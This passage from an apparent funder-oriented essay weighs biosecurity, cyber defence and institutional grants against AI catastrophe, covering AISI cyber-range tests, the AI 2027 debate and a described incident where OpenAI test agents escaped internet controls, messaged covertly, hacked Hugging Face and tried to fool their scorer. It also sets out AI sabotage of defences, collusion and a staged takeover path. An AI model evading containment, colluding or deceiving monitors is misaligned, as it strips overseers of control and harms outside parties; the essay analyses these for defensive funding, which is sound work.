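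The forecasts also give a better figure for the share of biosecurity spending that counts against AI risk than the invented half used earlier. Suppose a defence reduces every kind of human-caused epidemic by the same proportion. If the annual risk is R₀ without the AI capability and R₁ with it, then the share of the defence's benefit that is due to AI is

(R₁ − R₀) / R₁

If AI raises the risk from 0.3% to 1.5%, as forecast in the first survey, it accounts for 80% of the risk, and $52 million of Coefficient Giving's $65 million for biosecurity in 2025 would count as AI safety spending. If AI raises the risk only to 0.7%, the second panel's forecast for a five-fold effect on novices, the share is 57%, or about $37 million. If AI adds nothing, as the trial alone might suggest, the share is zero. Counting benefits against natural pandemics, which neither survey covered, would lower the first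 two shares. Biosecurity may still deserve funding whatever the share, but a funder who calls the money AI safety spending should say which forecast it relies on.

### Cyberattacks and the repair of flaws

The evidence that AI helps attackers is much stronger in computing, because a model can carry out the whole attack itself. AISI tests this on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model tries to break into. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* covers an April 2026 evaluation in which AISI noted that the best models of two years earlier could barely manage beginner tasks. By the time of the evaluation, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could finish a 32-step attack on a simulated company. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that it succeeded in six of ten attempts, and in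 three of ten against a simulated industrial control system. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, a trend that newer models then beat.

AISI next built a harder network, called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models took control of the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, an attacker with $100,000 could pay for almost 600 attempts.

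The test left out much of what protects a real organisation. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human or AI team watched the network or responded to alarms, and some standard Windows protections were off. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's view that the result is nevertheless "a floor, not a ceiling". Better tools or a human partner could make the models more dangerous, though alert defenders could also make the target harder. The most useful finding for funders may be that the security measures that failed against the newest models completely stopped GPT-5.6 Sol, a somewhat older model. Hardening a network therefore seems to delay the point at which AI models can break into it.

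How much time defenders have depends partly on when attackers can get comparable models without safeguards. Open models, which anyone can download and alter, trail the leading closed ones. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and has since found a shorter one. A hospital security team with a three-year grant will therefore face models several generations newer than those it had in mind when it applied.

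A grant for finding flaws reduces misuse only if someone repairs them and the people at risk install the repair. AI can speed up finding and repairing flaws. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a 2025 contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied patches for 11. These results don't show a fall in successful attacks. Installing a repair still depends on whether a hospital, for example, can take a machine out of service to update it, and some old equipment can't be updated at all.

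Fixing only some of a network's weaknesses can also do little to protect it. Suppose a network has ten independent ways in, and an attacker's model has a 30% chance of finding each. The model then has a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of finding at least one. Closing five of the ten lowers this only to 83%, while closing nine lowers it to 30%. Each repair lowers the risk by more than the one before. A funder with a small budget may therefore do better to secure a few organisations thoroughly, or to pay for measures that limit the damage once an attacker is inside. Repairs to software that many organisations share are different, because one repair closes the same hole for everyone who installs it.

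Hospitals, water companies and small charities have the most to gain from free cybersecurity help. A cyberattack on a hospital can kill patients, but most such attacks would remain local, so a funder concerned with catastrophe has to explain how one could lead to a wider disaster. That is more plausible when attackers disable power or water across a whole region, disrupt hospitals during an epidemic, or steal an advanced AI model and run it without safeguards. Those cases favour funding utilities, laboratories and AI developers over the average small organisation. A biological attack could cause mass death more directly than a cyberattack, but the evidence that AI helps people carry one out is weaker.

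### Which defences would be worth buying anyway?

Most defences in biosecurity and cybersecurity work against attackers whether or not they use AI. The exceptions are filters on a model's answers, checks on who may use a biological AI tool, and measures that stop thieves from copying a model.

After the December test, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to take unneeded services off the internet, fix flaws within hours instead of days, disconnect old systems they can't protect, and keep tested backups. He admitted that none of this advice was new, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, but AI makes following it more urgent.

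Participants in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable called early warning and emergency response "no-regret" because they reduce the damage from many kinds of threat. The case for funding them therefore depends less on forecasts about AI. Mauroni, who wrote *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* and is sceptical about AI-made plagues, could still support wastewater monitoring for its use against ordinary disease.

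However, a defence that is useful against many threats may be poor against the attack that matters most. War on the Rocks makes this complaint about American biodefence, which for years used the same systems against natural disease and deliberate attack. A funder can test for this problem by asking whether it would buy a different version of the defence if AI were the only concern. With wastewater monitoring it probably would, spending more on sequencing that can recognise an unfamiliar engineered germ and less on counting known flu strains, but it would buy the same offline backup either way.

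A philanthropist shouldn't necessarily fund a defence just because it would be worth buying anyway. If its everyday benefits are obvious, other people have reasons to pay for it too.

### Would companies and governments pay?

Large companies pay for their own cybersecurity because they bear much of the loss from an attack. AI developers have commercial and legal reasons to guard their models, and OpenAI has pledged to help defend essential services. Governments are also working on defence, and ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* mentions that GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, is building an AI-powered national cyber defence, though it may take five years. The gaps are among the poorer organisations that Zaremba wants to help, and in cases where the people who could fix a problem don't suffer from it, such as the volunteers who maintain free software that banks and hospitals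 rely on.

DNA companies are in a similar position to those volunteers. A company that screens carefully pays for the checks and delays its customers, while the benefit goes to everyone. A rival that skips screening can charge less. A law requiring all companies to screen removes that advantage at little cost to the government, so a grant supporting such a law might achieve far more than the same money spent on screening.

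The survey can be used for a rough calculation if we invent a campaign's effect. Suppose a $10 million campaign raised the chance that the whole package of AI safeguards and mandatory screening is adopted by one percentage point. If the package lowers annual risk by 0.85 percentage points, the campaign lowers it by 0.0085 points. For an epidemic with 100,000 deaths, the survey's minimum, that prevents 8.5 deaths a year on average. The cost is about $1.2 million per life if the package lasts one year, and $118,000 if it lasts ten. For an epidemic with 10 million deaths, each life would cost a hundredth as much. The case for the campaign therefore depends mostly on how bad the worst epidemics would be and how long the law would last, and the survey doesn't include estimates of either.

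Governments pay for most medicines and stockpiles against biological attack, and private donors spend little by comparison. For 2026, the US administration proposed cutting $361 million from BARDA, the agency that funds the development of emergency medicines. Congress rejected the cut, which was more than five times what Coefficient Giving spent on all biosecurity in 2025. A philanthropist could not have filled the gap, but paying people to explain the agency's work to Congress might have been worthwhile. *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats*, by Swett and Patel of Blueprint Biosecurity, likewise argues for removing constraints on the US body that coordinates emergency medicines.

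Governments also tend to fund defences against the kind of attack that happened last. After someone posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001, US biodefence spending rose from roughly $700 million to about $4 billion in a year. For about a decade, nearly half of the national emergency stockpile's budget went to a single anthrax vaccine. Private funders can therefore help by funding defences against kinds of attack that haven't happened yet, provided a government wouldn't soon have bought them anyway. If a respirator stockpile lasts 20 years and the government would have bought the same one two years later, the grant adds two years of protection and mostly saves the government money.

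### Have funders been watching the wrong attackers?

Much of the evidence above concerns novices, a focus that critics consider a mistake. Mauroni quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, who works on biosecurity in Britain. They call the field "overly focused on a single 'lone wolf virus terrorist' model" and say this leaves states and terrorist groups under-examined.

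Richard Moulange, an AI and biosecurity specialist at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, made a more specific version of the criticism in January 2026. He told Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that he and his colleagues had compared five types of attacker, from novices to highly capable groups. They expected AI to help those in the middle most, such as people with relevant doctorates, because a novice may fail even with good advice and a state programme may not need it. Wiblin added that who benefits most depends on how hard the weapon is to make. For something nobody has ever made, perhaps only a state would be close enough to succeeding for AI to make the difference.

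One argument for focusing on novices is that there are far more of them. The total effect is the number of would-be attackers multiplied by the increase in each one's chance of success. Suppose AI raises the chance for 20 skilled people from 1% to 3%, and for 1,000 novices from 0.001% to 0.01%. The skilled group adds 0.4 expected successes and the novices add 0.09. It would take more than 4,400 novices to match the skilled group. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. To settle the disagreement, the two sides would have to find out how many people at each level of skill want to cause mass death, and how much AI helps them. Hong and colleagues' trial measured how much AI helps, but only for novices. Moulange is glad that researchers can measure this, as long as they measure the effect on experts too.

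In *The Lucretius Problem of Biosecurity*, oliviahelens argues that biological weapons suit governments that want to attack without admitting it, because it is hard to prove who was responsible. Screening commercial DNA orders does little against a state that makes its own DNA. Moulange therefore favours AI tools that could show whether a germ was engineered and by whom, since a government that expects to be identified has a reason not to attack. These tools would do less to deter a cult that wants the world to end, but clean air and respirators protect against attacks by either. If the critics are right, a biosecurity funder could stay in the field but should move some money from chatbot filters and order screening to attribution, detection and physical protection.

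Moulange also thinks the field has put too little into defensive technology. "We're barely starting," he told Wiblin, and he said there were few new companies for something that governments call a defining security challenge. His complaint is already partly out of date on funding, since Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants more than doubled in 2026 and the OpenAI Foundation has since paid for SecureBio's expansion. But he attributed much of the shortage to a lack of people who understand both the science and how to run a company, because such people have many other offers. More money can't produce them quickly. A funder who has run out of good applicants should expect the next dollar to do more in training or another field than in a larger round of the same grants.

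## Do the same grants help against an AI that escapes control?

Funders who pay for DNA checks, respirators and safer hospital networks mostly have human attackers in mind. Many of the people most worried about AI fear a system that pursues its own ends and that nobody can shut down, and they doubt that stockpiling respirators would help much against it. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that traditional defence planning deals with states and other human groups, not with "a powerful, self-directed AI system".

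An AI that escapes control could use the same weapons as a terrorist. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, describes dangerous AI capabilities as ones that could cause mass harm through malicious people, misaligned AI or a malfunction. A germ designed by an AI would have to reach people's lungs just as a terrorist's would, so the same barriers might help. But a very capable AI might be much better at getting round them, and people might no longer be able to trust the tools they defend themselves with.

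### The means a hostile AI would need

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years. In its darker ending, an AI called Consensus-1 has covered much of the world's open land with factories by 2030, and people are in its way. It releases a dozen slow-acting pathogens in major cities, waits until they have infected almost everyone, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones to kill the survivors.

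Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, disputed this ending in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He expects superhuman AI later than 2027 but accepts the early date for the sake of argument. He objects that the story has the leading AI's powers grow enormously while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same, even though it also has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that people could make pathogens, hacking and persuasion each a far less reliable means for an AI to destroy humanity.

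Against pathogens he proposes cleaner air, tests that detect infection within hours, and ways to strengthen the immune system. He guesses that these would cut transmission by factors of 4, 3 and 1.5, which multiply to an 18-fold reduction, near the top of his range of 10 to 20. He says this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. In a population without immunity, one person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others. An 18-fold cut would lower that to between 0.7 and 1, so outbreaks would die out or barely sustain themselves. A tenfold cut, the bottom of his range, would leave it at 1.2 to 1.8, so measles would still spread.

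The factor of 4 for clean air is also far better than anything the care-home trials found. If air cleaning reduced transmission by only 8%, the English trial's estimate for infections, the three measures together would cut transmission about fivefold. That is probably too pessimistic, because the trial's filters were so weak. But much of Buterin's biological argument depends on equipment that works much better than anything tested in occupied buildings.

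Buterin thinks these defences might deter an AI that already holds a powerful position, because it would have a lot to lose from an attack with a high chance of even partial failure. He doesn't claim that the defences would let people win a biological war. He admits his biological measures don't cover mirror life or mosquito-sized drones, but he thinks neither could produce the sudden, clean victory in the scenario.

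All this has three preconditions. Local authorities that the hostile AI doesn't control must run physical security, the AI must be unable to disable everyone's defences by hacking them, and it must not control information so thoroughly that nobody tries to defend themselves. Buterin thinks the first depends on choices governments make in the next few years. He spends most of the rest of the essay on the other two.

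He expects defenders to win at cybersecurity eventually, because a software developer can use the best flaw-finding AI before releasing a program. Some flaws would remain where people poorly describe what they want, or where nobody cares much about security, but he thinks neither exception applies to the systems that keep people alive. Part of his evidence, a trend of falling error rates in code, deserves little weight because it comes from a survey produced by an AI research tool. He also argues that if a hundred million superhuman AIs couldn't write secure code, superintelligence would be less formidable than it is in the scenario. That argument is good only if some of those AIs work for the defenders.

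To counter persuasion, Buterin wants a less centralised flow of information, and AI assistants that run on people's own devices and serve their interests. A Taiwanese app that checks messages for scams and rumours is an early example. Getting such tools to everyone in time would be very hard, so he suggests starting with the politicians, officials and programmers who would make the critical decisions.

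He still supports alignment research, more openness from AI companies and slower development of superintelligence, which would leave more time to build defences. He rejects the idea that the only hope is to make sure one dominant AI is benevolent. A society that relies on a single AI has nothing to fall back on if that AI is misaligned. He calls his arguments speculative and says nobody should act as though they were nearly certain.

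### Unguarded routes and sabotaged defences

*Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) reposted the essay with comments. In the discussion, the researcher Abram Demski thought that a superintelligent AI would probably find a better method than any specific plan people can think of. If he is right, showing that pathogens, hacking and persuasion are each unreliable doesn't establish that people are safe, because the AI might use a method nobody has considered.

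Demski's other objection is that the AIs trying to take over would also be building the defences. In AI 2027, the best AIs cooperate with one another and do nearly all the research. If one defensive technology would block their takeover, they could fail to invent it or produce a poor version. Kokotajlo adds that they could avoid suspicion by making a show of funding many defensive projects while neglecting the few that would stop them, because people wouldn't agree on which those were.

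Tom Davidson was more hopeful about catching such sabotage. He suggested asking the AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and asking human experts for their own list. If the experts found an excellent idea that the AI had missed, its developers would have some evidence that it was holding back, and could train it to stop. Kokotajlo doubted that this would settle much. He said outside experts could already list things OpenAI ought to do to prevent a dangerous concentration of power, and the company's failure to do them hasn't persuaded most people that it is acting in bad faith. Lukas Finnveden replied that a few complaints wouldn't work but overwhelming pressure would, and that a company's whole staff might be able to put that much pressure on its AI. Kokotajlo accepted this for a company whose staff all distrusted the AI, but he had been imagining one whose leaders trusted it.

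Defences installed early are less exposed to this objection. An AI first built in 2029 cannot have designed a respirator stockpiled in 2027. The AI might still persuade officials to throw the respirator away, or attack in a way that makes it useless. But the simple equipment that biosecurity funders favour stockpiling is harder to sabotage than some of Buterin's examples, such as a wearable device that prints and injects treatments for unfamiliar infections.

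The two sides also measure success differently. Kokotajlo agrees that good defences could prevent a single decisive strike and suspects that a real conflict would be messier than his scenario, but he doesn't think that would save humanity. France might protect its power grid from superhuman hackers, but to stay independent it would have to defeat a robot army built by the world's two largest economies. So the same defence could be worth a lot to a funder who wants some people to survive, and much less to one who wants people to stay in charge.

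Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about superintelligence, offered a more practical objection, though he hadn't yet read the essay. He asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of delusions that chatbots encouraged, if defensive AI naturally keeps ahead of destructive AI. Governments didn't shut down dangerous virus research after Covid-19 either, or invest massively in defences. These examples show that a useful defence may never appear because nobody pays for it, even if it is technically possible. Grants can sometimes fix that lack of funding.

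### Speed, rivals and the size of the lead

Much of this disagreement depends on how far the leading AI gets ahead of the rest. In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin explained that the lead depends on how AI capabilities grow. If all AIs improve exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between the capabilities of the first- and second-place AIs stays fixed. For example, if capabilities double every seven months, an AI six months ahead is always about 1.8 times as capable as its rival. If the growth rate itself rises, the ratio widens.

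A simple formula shows how quickly that can happen. Let capability grow as 1/(T − t), where t is the date in months and T is the date at which growth would become infinite. An AI with a six-month lead is then

(T − t + 6) / (T − t)

times as capable as the runner-up. Two years before T the ratio is 1.25, six months before T it is 2, and one month before T it is 7. Capability has no agreed unit, and no real system will become infinitely capable, but the example explains why Buterin and Kokotajlo can attach such different importance to the same lead. Kokotajlo thinks six months is probably too much for a friendly AI to make up during rapid growth. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, but expects that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than that.

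Davidson replied that six months might matter little, because both a takeover and the defences against it need physical equipment that takes years to build. Suppose the hostile AI needs B months to prepare its attack. A friendly AI reaches the same ability L months later and then needs D months to install a defence. People are exposed for

L + D − B

months if the result is positive, and the defence is ready in time if it is not. With a six-month lag, a year to install filters and two years to build a robot army, defenders finish six months early. If the attack needs only three months because it uses existing computers and laboratories, people are exposed for 15 months.

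Grants can help here without changing anyone's place in the race. If a funder pays to install the defence before either AI reaches the dangerous level, L and D no longer matter. This favours equipment that already works over research that will be useful only once a friendly AI is available to finish it. It also favours starting early, since Buterin and Kokotajlo agree that defence is more likely to succeed if superhuman AI arrives later. Buterin cited a seven-month doubling time for the length of tasks AI could complete alone. The UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests have since shown quicker doubling, so recent evidence supports those who expect faster progress, at least in computing.

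Several rival AIs help only if at least one is on people's side. Suppose five companies each have a 10% chance of building a trustworthy superhuman AI. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one company succeeds is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). If all five use the same method and it works either for everyone or for nobody, the chance is still 10%. Demski thinks even hundreds of companies might not help much, because they would train their AIs in similar ways on similar data. Stacking similar alignment techniques is less effective for the same reason, since a common cause can make them fail together.

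Finnveden worries that several misaligned AIs would cooperate to defeat humanity and share the gains. Davidson thinks at least one might prefer to report the others for a reward, particularly since people can use courts and contracts to make their promises credible. Finnveden favours trying such deals but doubts that people would offer enough. Thane Ruthenis argues that people couldn't enforce a bargain with a superintelligence or even check that the bargain was genuine, because any checking tool the AI supplied could contain a trap.

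Finding a way to tell whether an AI is trustworthy, a narrower task that Eli Lifland pointed to, might matter more than building a trustworthy rival. A misaligned AI would have to stop people from discovering such a method, perhaps for a long time. A grant for this work could therefore help people decide which defences to trust, as well as which AI to use.

### Closing one route or several

Suppose a hostile AI can choose between four routes, and the table gives its chance of success by each one. The numbers are invented.

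| Route | No new defences | Biosecurity only | Defences in three fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogens | 90% | 30% | 30% |
| Hacking | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Persuasion | 75% | 75% | 45% |
| A route nobody has guarded | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Best available route | 90% | 80% | 50% |

If a funder pays only for biosecurity, the AI's chance of succeeding with pathogens falls by 60 percentage points, but its best chance by any route falls by only 10, because it switches to hacking. Each defence is therefore worth more when the others are also in place, which is a much better argument for funding several fields than the fact that there are several dangers. A funder who can afford only one of the three defences gets little for the money unless someone else pays for the others.

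The same table illustrates Buterin's point about deterrence. If the AI expects a 60% chance of getting what it wants by waiting, it attacks in the first two columns and waits in the third. The table also illustrates Demski's objection if the unguarded route's chance of success is 85% instead of 50%. The AI then attacks in every column, because defences in all three fields lower its best chance only from 90% to 85%.

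Nobody knows how well the unguarded route would work, and it could depend on the AI's ability. Defences in known fields are more likely to matter against the first AI that tries to escape control than against one that has had years to improve. The defences may also depend on each other. A hacker who disables a network of germ detectors makes a biological attack easier, though respirators would still work because they contain no software.

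Kokotajlo would still concentrate on making the most powerful AIs trustworthy. He agrees with Buterin that it is better to "armor the sheep" than to hunt wolves, when people have the choice. But societies prevent murder mainly by catching murderers, because they can't put everyone in body armour, and he thinks the same will be true of superintelligence. He invited Buterin and Davidson to write a few pages on how their version of events would unfold, and expected Buterin to have trouble explaining who builds the defensive tools and when. Funders could ask for a similar account from an applicant who says a defensive technology will protect people from superhuman AI.

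### Biology may get more dangerous first

Coefficient Giving already counts AI as a possible attacker. Its call for biosecurity proposals, which closed in May 2026, sought projects to keep "terrorists, states, or AI agents" from acquiring powerful biological weapons. The call divided the work into four categories: reducing the spread of germs, technical safeguards and rules, policy and advocacy, and bringing people into the field.

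Its examples are less about AI agents than that phrase suggests. It lists seven hypothetical projects under technical safeguards, including testing whether AI helps experts make dangerous new pathogens, checking whether a well-funded group could get round AI companies' protections, and distinguishing honest users from harmful ones. None of them involves an AI acting for itself. The projects on respirators and clean air would still help against such an AI.

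An AI with no body would need people or machines to do its laboratory work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, says in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that agents may increasingly coordinate specialised biological tools throughout a project, including planning experiments and running automated laboratories. That could help a scientist, a criminal or an AI pursuing its own plan. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) argues that monitoring bioengineering equipment could make it much harder for an AI to gain a decisive advantage, and would also obstruct terrorists. As with DNA screening, the protection depends on how many laboratories and suppliers take part.

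*AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) argues against building superintelligence quickly in the hope that it will protect everyone from engineered plagues. Safeguards on AI models can be bypassed, and at least one company will probably release a model without good ones. Even perfect safeguards wouldn't be enough, because AI speeds up biological research in general. If a century of ordinary research would reveal how to make a germ that kills everyone, an AI that compresses that century into a decade would bring the danger forward to about 2036, even if it never helped anyone make a weapon. People would also have much less time to notice the danger and agree on rules.

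According to this argument, AI can remove the biological danger completely only once it is powerful enough to control what every human biologist does. Reaching that point quickly shortens the dangerous period but leaves less time to learn how to control the AI. Biological risk is therefore lowest in the futures where the risk of an AI takeover is highest.

One reader objected that the argument assumes AI speeds up dangerous research but not the work of managing it, and pointed to cybersecurity, where defenders who get a powerful model first can fix the flaws it finds. But many hospitals and utilities don't install fixes promptly. Another reader thought governments may have been able for decades to engineer a world-ending pathogen, for perhaps $100 million, and had no reason to. A third suggested steering AI towards monitoring and defence instead of treating progress as something that can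 only go faster or slower.

The claim that the balance between attack and defence is "not relevant here" is also too strong. New knowledge could raise the chance of extinction above zero whatever defenders do, but the size of the increase depends on whether people have respirators, clean air and early warnings, which a funder can influence.

The argument supports a mixed portfolio mainly because the balance of risks depends on how fast AI improves. If it improves slowly, human attackers have years to exploit better biology, but defenders also have years to install protection that might later help against an AI. If it improves very fast, both groups have little time, and most of the remaining danger comes from the AI itself. A funder that doesn't know which to expect has a reason to support both biosecurity and alignment, though that reason is weaker if AI improves too fast for alignment research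 to produce anything useful in time.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems, and had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face's systems, though nobody had asked them to attack another company.

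Ajeya Cotra, who took part in an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, gives her personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They had already found a way to work out the answers to their test, but they believed an automated scorer would also check their method, so most of the attackers were looking for information that would help them fool it. They were wrong about the scorer, according to OpenAI, and the attack did not improve their results.

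The incident shows that AI agents can breach an outside company's systems without instructions from a person, which was still an open question when Buterin and Kokotajlo argued in 2025. It also gives the critics some support. The agents communicated through software that nobody had meant them to use for messages, a small example of an unguarded route. They cooperated across separate tasks, and some risked failing their own to help the group. Finnveden's worry about collusion now has some evidence behind it, but these agents came from one company and had similar training, so the incident is weak evidence about whether rival companies' AIs would cooperate.

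People were slow to see what was happening. A team at OpenAI noticed some of the messages in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant the messages were. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents four days later.

None of this shows how a superhuman AI would behave. The agents were trying to pass a test, not to gain lasting control. They interfered with one another, and OpenAI stopped them once it understood what they were doing. They hid some of their actions, but mainly from an automated scorer. The incident contains no evidence about biological weapons, and it doesn't show that an AI could overcome prepared defenders who were watching for it. Some of the flaws the agents used were previously unknown, but people also find and repair such flaws, as Buterin expects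 defenders to do.

Cotra is much more alarmed. She thinks the incident is more than halfway from the simpler cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. In her scenario, agents first hide a lasting presence inside an AI company and weaken the systems that might detect it. They then recruit newer models, and the company hands over more and more of its work to those models. By the time governments and armies depend on the models, the agents can seize power. She expected frontier agents to be capable of the first step within about six months, or by early 2027. One reader wondered whether "rogue agency" was the right description for a system that might just be trying very hard to finish its task.

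"More than 50%" is a judgement with no agreed scale, and each later step could fail. But a takeover like this would begin inside the company, where clean air and well-protected hospitals can't interrupt it. Grants for monitoring AI agents, limiting what they can reach and investigating their behaviour could interrupt it. OpenAI says it is strengthening its own controls, so philanthropists may do more good by paying for scrutiny that a company wouldn't commission or would limit. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the independent investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July. The agents' activity inside OpenAI continued until 19 July.

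### Sorting grants by attacker

Whether a grant helps against an AI as well as a person depends on how the defense it funds works. A respirator stops particles regardless of who released them. A repaired network stops attackers only until they find another flaw, and a more capable AI will find one sooner. A chatbot's refusal to help a terrorist build a weapon does not stop an AI that tries to build one itself.

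| What the grant does | Examples | Why it belongs here |
|---|---|---|
| Helps against people and AI systems | Respirators and air disinfection; control of DNA orders and laboratory equipment; protection against copying of AI models | The attacker needs to reach people's lungs, obtain materials or move a model, whoever the attacker is |
| Only buys time | Faster repair of software flaws; ordinary network security; early detection of germs; rapid vaccine development | A better attacker can find new flaws, hide for longer or change the weapon |
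| Helps against people alone | Filters that refuse dangerous requests; checks on who uses a chatbot; work to find terrorists; tracing a germ to the government that made it | The barrier depends on a person needing the AI's help, or fearing discovery and punishment |

Monitoring and control of AI agents belongs in the first group too, if it also catches criminals who try to use a company's agents for an attack. Alignment research doesn't fit any row, since its main purpose is to stop the AI from becoming an attacker.

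What each barrier can stop will change as AI improves. A very capable AI might trick a DNA company or persuade someone to order materials for it, and controlling supplies would then only delay it. Even clean air may only delay the harm from a germ that survives outdoors for years. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Snyder-Beattie says that some of his proposed defences could be surprisingly cheap, at least as stopgaps until costlier ones are ready. The table is based on how each barrier is supposed to work, not on evidence that it has stopped an AI.

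A grant that buys time is worth making if someone has a plan for using that time. Six months of stronger network security could let a company finish checking a model before giving it more access, but would achieve little if everyone carried on as before. Buterin says some technologies for securing computer hardware could also help countries verify a treaty that limits the most advanced chips. A grant for that work could delay attacks on networks and help slow the development of the AI that might carry them out.

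A funder worried only about loss of control should therefore judge a biosecurity programme by its parts. In Coefficient Giving's call, respirators, air disinfection and screening of DNA orders belong in the first group. Filters that detect misuse and work on finding bioterrorists belong in the third. The call doesn't divide its expected $100 million or more between these projects, so an outsider can't calculate how much would help against an AI. Coefficient Giving also lists rapidly adaptable medicines and early detection through genetic sequencing among the work it is much less likely to fund. That choice is easier to defend if the threat is a highly capable AI than if it is a state or a terrorist group, against which a few weeks' warning might be enough.

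## Does work on jobs, children and institutions lower catastrophic risk?

A respirator or a repaired server puts a barrier in front of an attacker. Retraining workers, studying how children use chatbots and strengthening legislatures don't do that, so these grants need a different reason to be in a budget for AI risk. Funders offer three reasons and often merge them:

- the harm is worth reducing for its own sake;
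- the harm is a risk factor, meaning a condition that causes no catastrophe itself but weakens the defences against one;
- the work builds public trust, expertise or political support that will later help against larger dangers.

These aims need different evidence. If a retraining programme is meant to help unemployed clerks, it succeeds when they find good jobs. If it is meant to protect society's defences, somebody also has to show that unemployment would have weakened those defences. If it is meant to win political support, it succeeds when the clerks' union backs a law on dangerous AI, which might happen even if the retraining fails.

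### Harms that matter in their own right

Losing a job hurts people whether or not AI ever threatens civilisation, so many grants would easily pass if the only test were whether they do good. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the field shouldn't draw a sharp boundary between catastrophic harms and other harms. A funder can agree and still have to choose between them. If its stated goal is to reduce harm of any size from AI, a jobs programme belongs in the portfolio but has to compete with every other way of helping people, including ones unrelated to AI. If the goal is to lower the chance of catastrophe, the improvement in workers' lives is a welcome side effect that the funder can't count towards it.

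### Conditions that weaken every defence

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also discuss what weakens their three barriers against extinction. Even a regional war that never spreads can stop governments from cooperating against other dangers. One disaster can also remove the protection against the next, as happened in the deadliest accident in aviation history. Two planes collided on a runway after a terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic to theirs, and the congestion prevented planes from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off. Slow changes can weaken the barriers too. For example, people may find it harder to recover from a global disaster as countries specialise and depend more on one another.

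*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political effects of existing AI systems could make other existential risks worse. It proposes mechanisms but does not estimate how large their effects are, and it calls for research to do so.

Working on a risk factor is attractive because it can affect every barrier against every danger. Suppose there are five separate dangers, each with the 1% extinction risk used earlier, for a total of 5%. If better institutions cut the chance of failure at each of the three barriers by a relative 5%, each risk would fall by about 14% (1 − 0.95³), and the total by 0.71 percentage points. Halving the chance that one of the dangers gets past prevention would remove only 0.5 points. But if better institutions cut each barrier's chance of failure by only a relative 1%, the total would fall by just 0.15 points.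 The two options reduce risk equally when that cut is about 3.5%.

Nobody knows which side of that line a real programme would fall on. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call it "an open and important question" whether reducing specific risks, groups of risks or underlying factors does the most good at the margin. The small scale of such programmes relative to the problem gives some reason for doubt. At $5,000 a person, a $10 million retraining programme would reach 2,000 people, too few to change how well a country handles a pandemic. Like the grant for research on ultraviolet light, the programme could matter only by changing how a government spends a much larger budget.

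### Losing influence without a disaster

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that the loss of people's jobs is itself a step in the catastrophe.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well because people vote and choose what to buy, and because these systems can't run without human work. Workers receive about 60% of US national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated, and even a dictator needs soldiers who will obey. If AI does the work and the policing, those reasons disappear. They compare the result to states that are funded by oil revenue and therefore depend less on their citizens.

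Competition could leave people rich but no longer in control of the economy. In a more severe case, AI systems could outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities. Aligning each AI with its operator wouldn't be enough to prevent either outcome.

If Kulveit and colleagues are right, work on jobs and institutions can reduce catastrophic risk directly, but some obvious remedies may backfire. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes a similar path, in which widespread AI leads to job losses that leave people unable to meet their basic needs, and recommends ensuring those needs are met. Kulveit and colleagues warn that when a state pays everyone's income out of AI profits, it gains power over citizens whose taxes it no longer needs. They also expect limits on AI decision-making to be mostly stopgaps, because firms will have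 strong incentives to evade them and countries that adopt them may fall behind. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.
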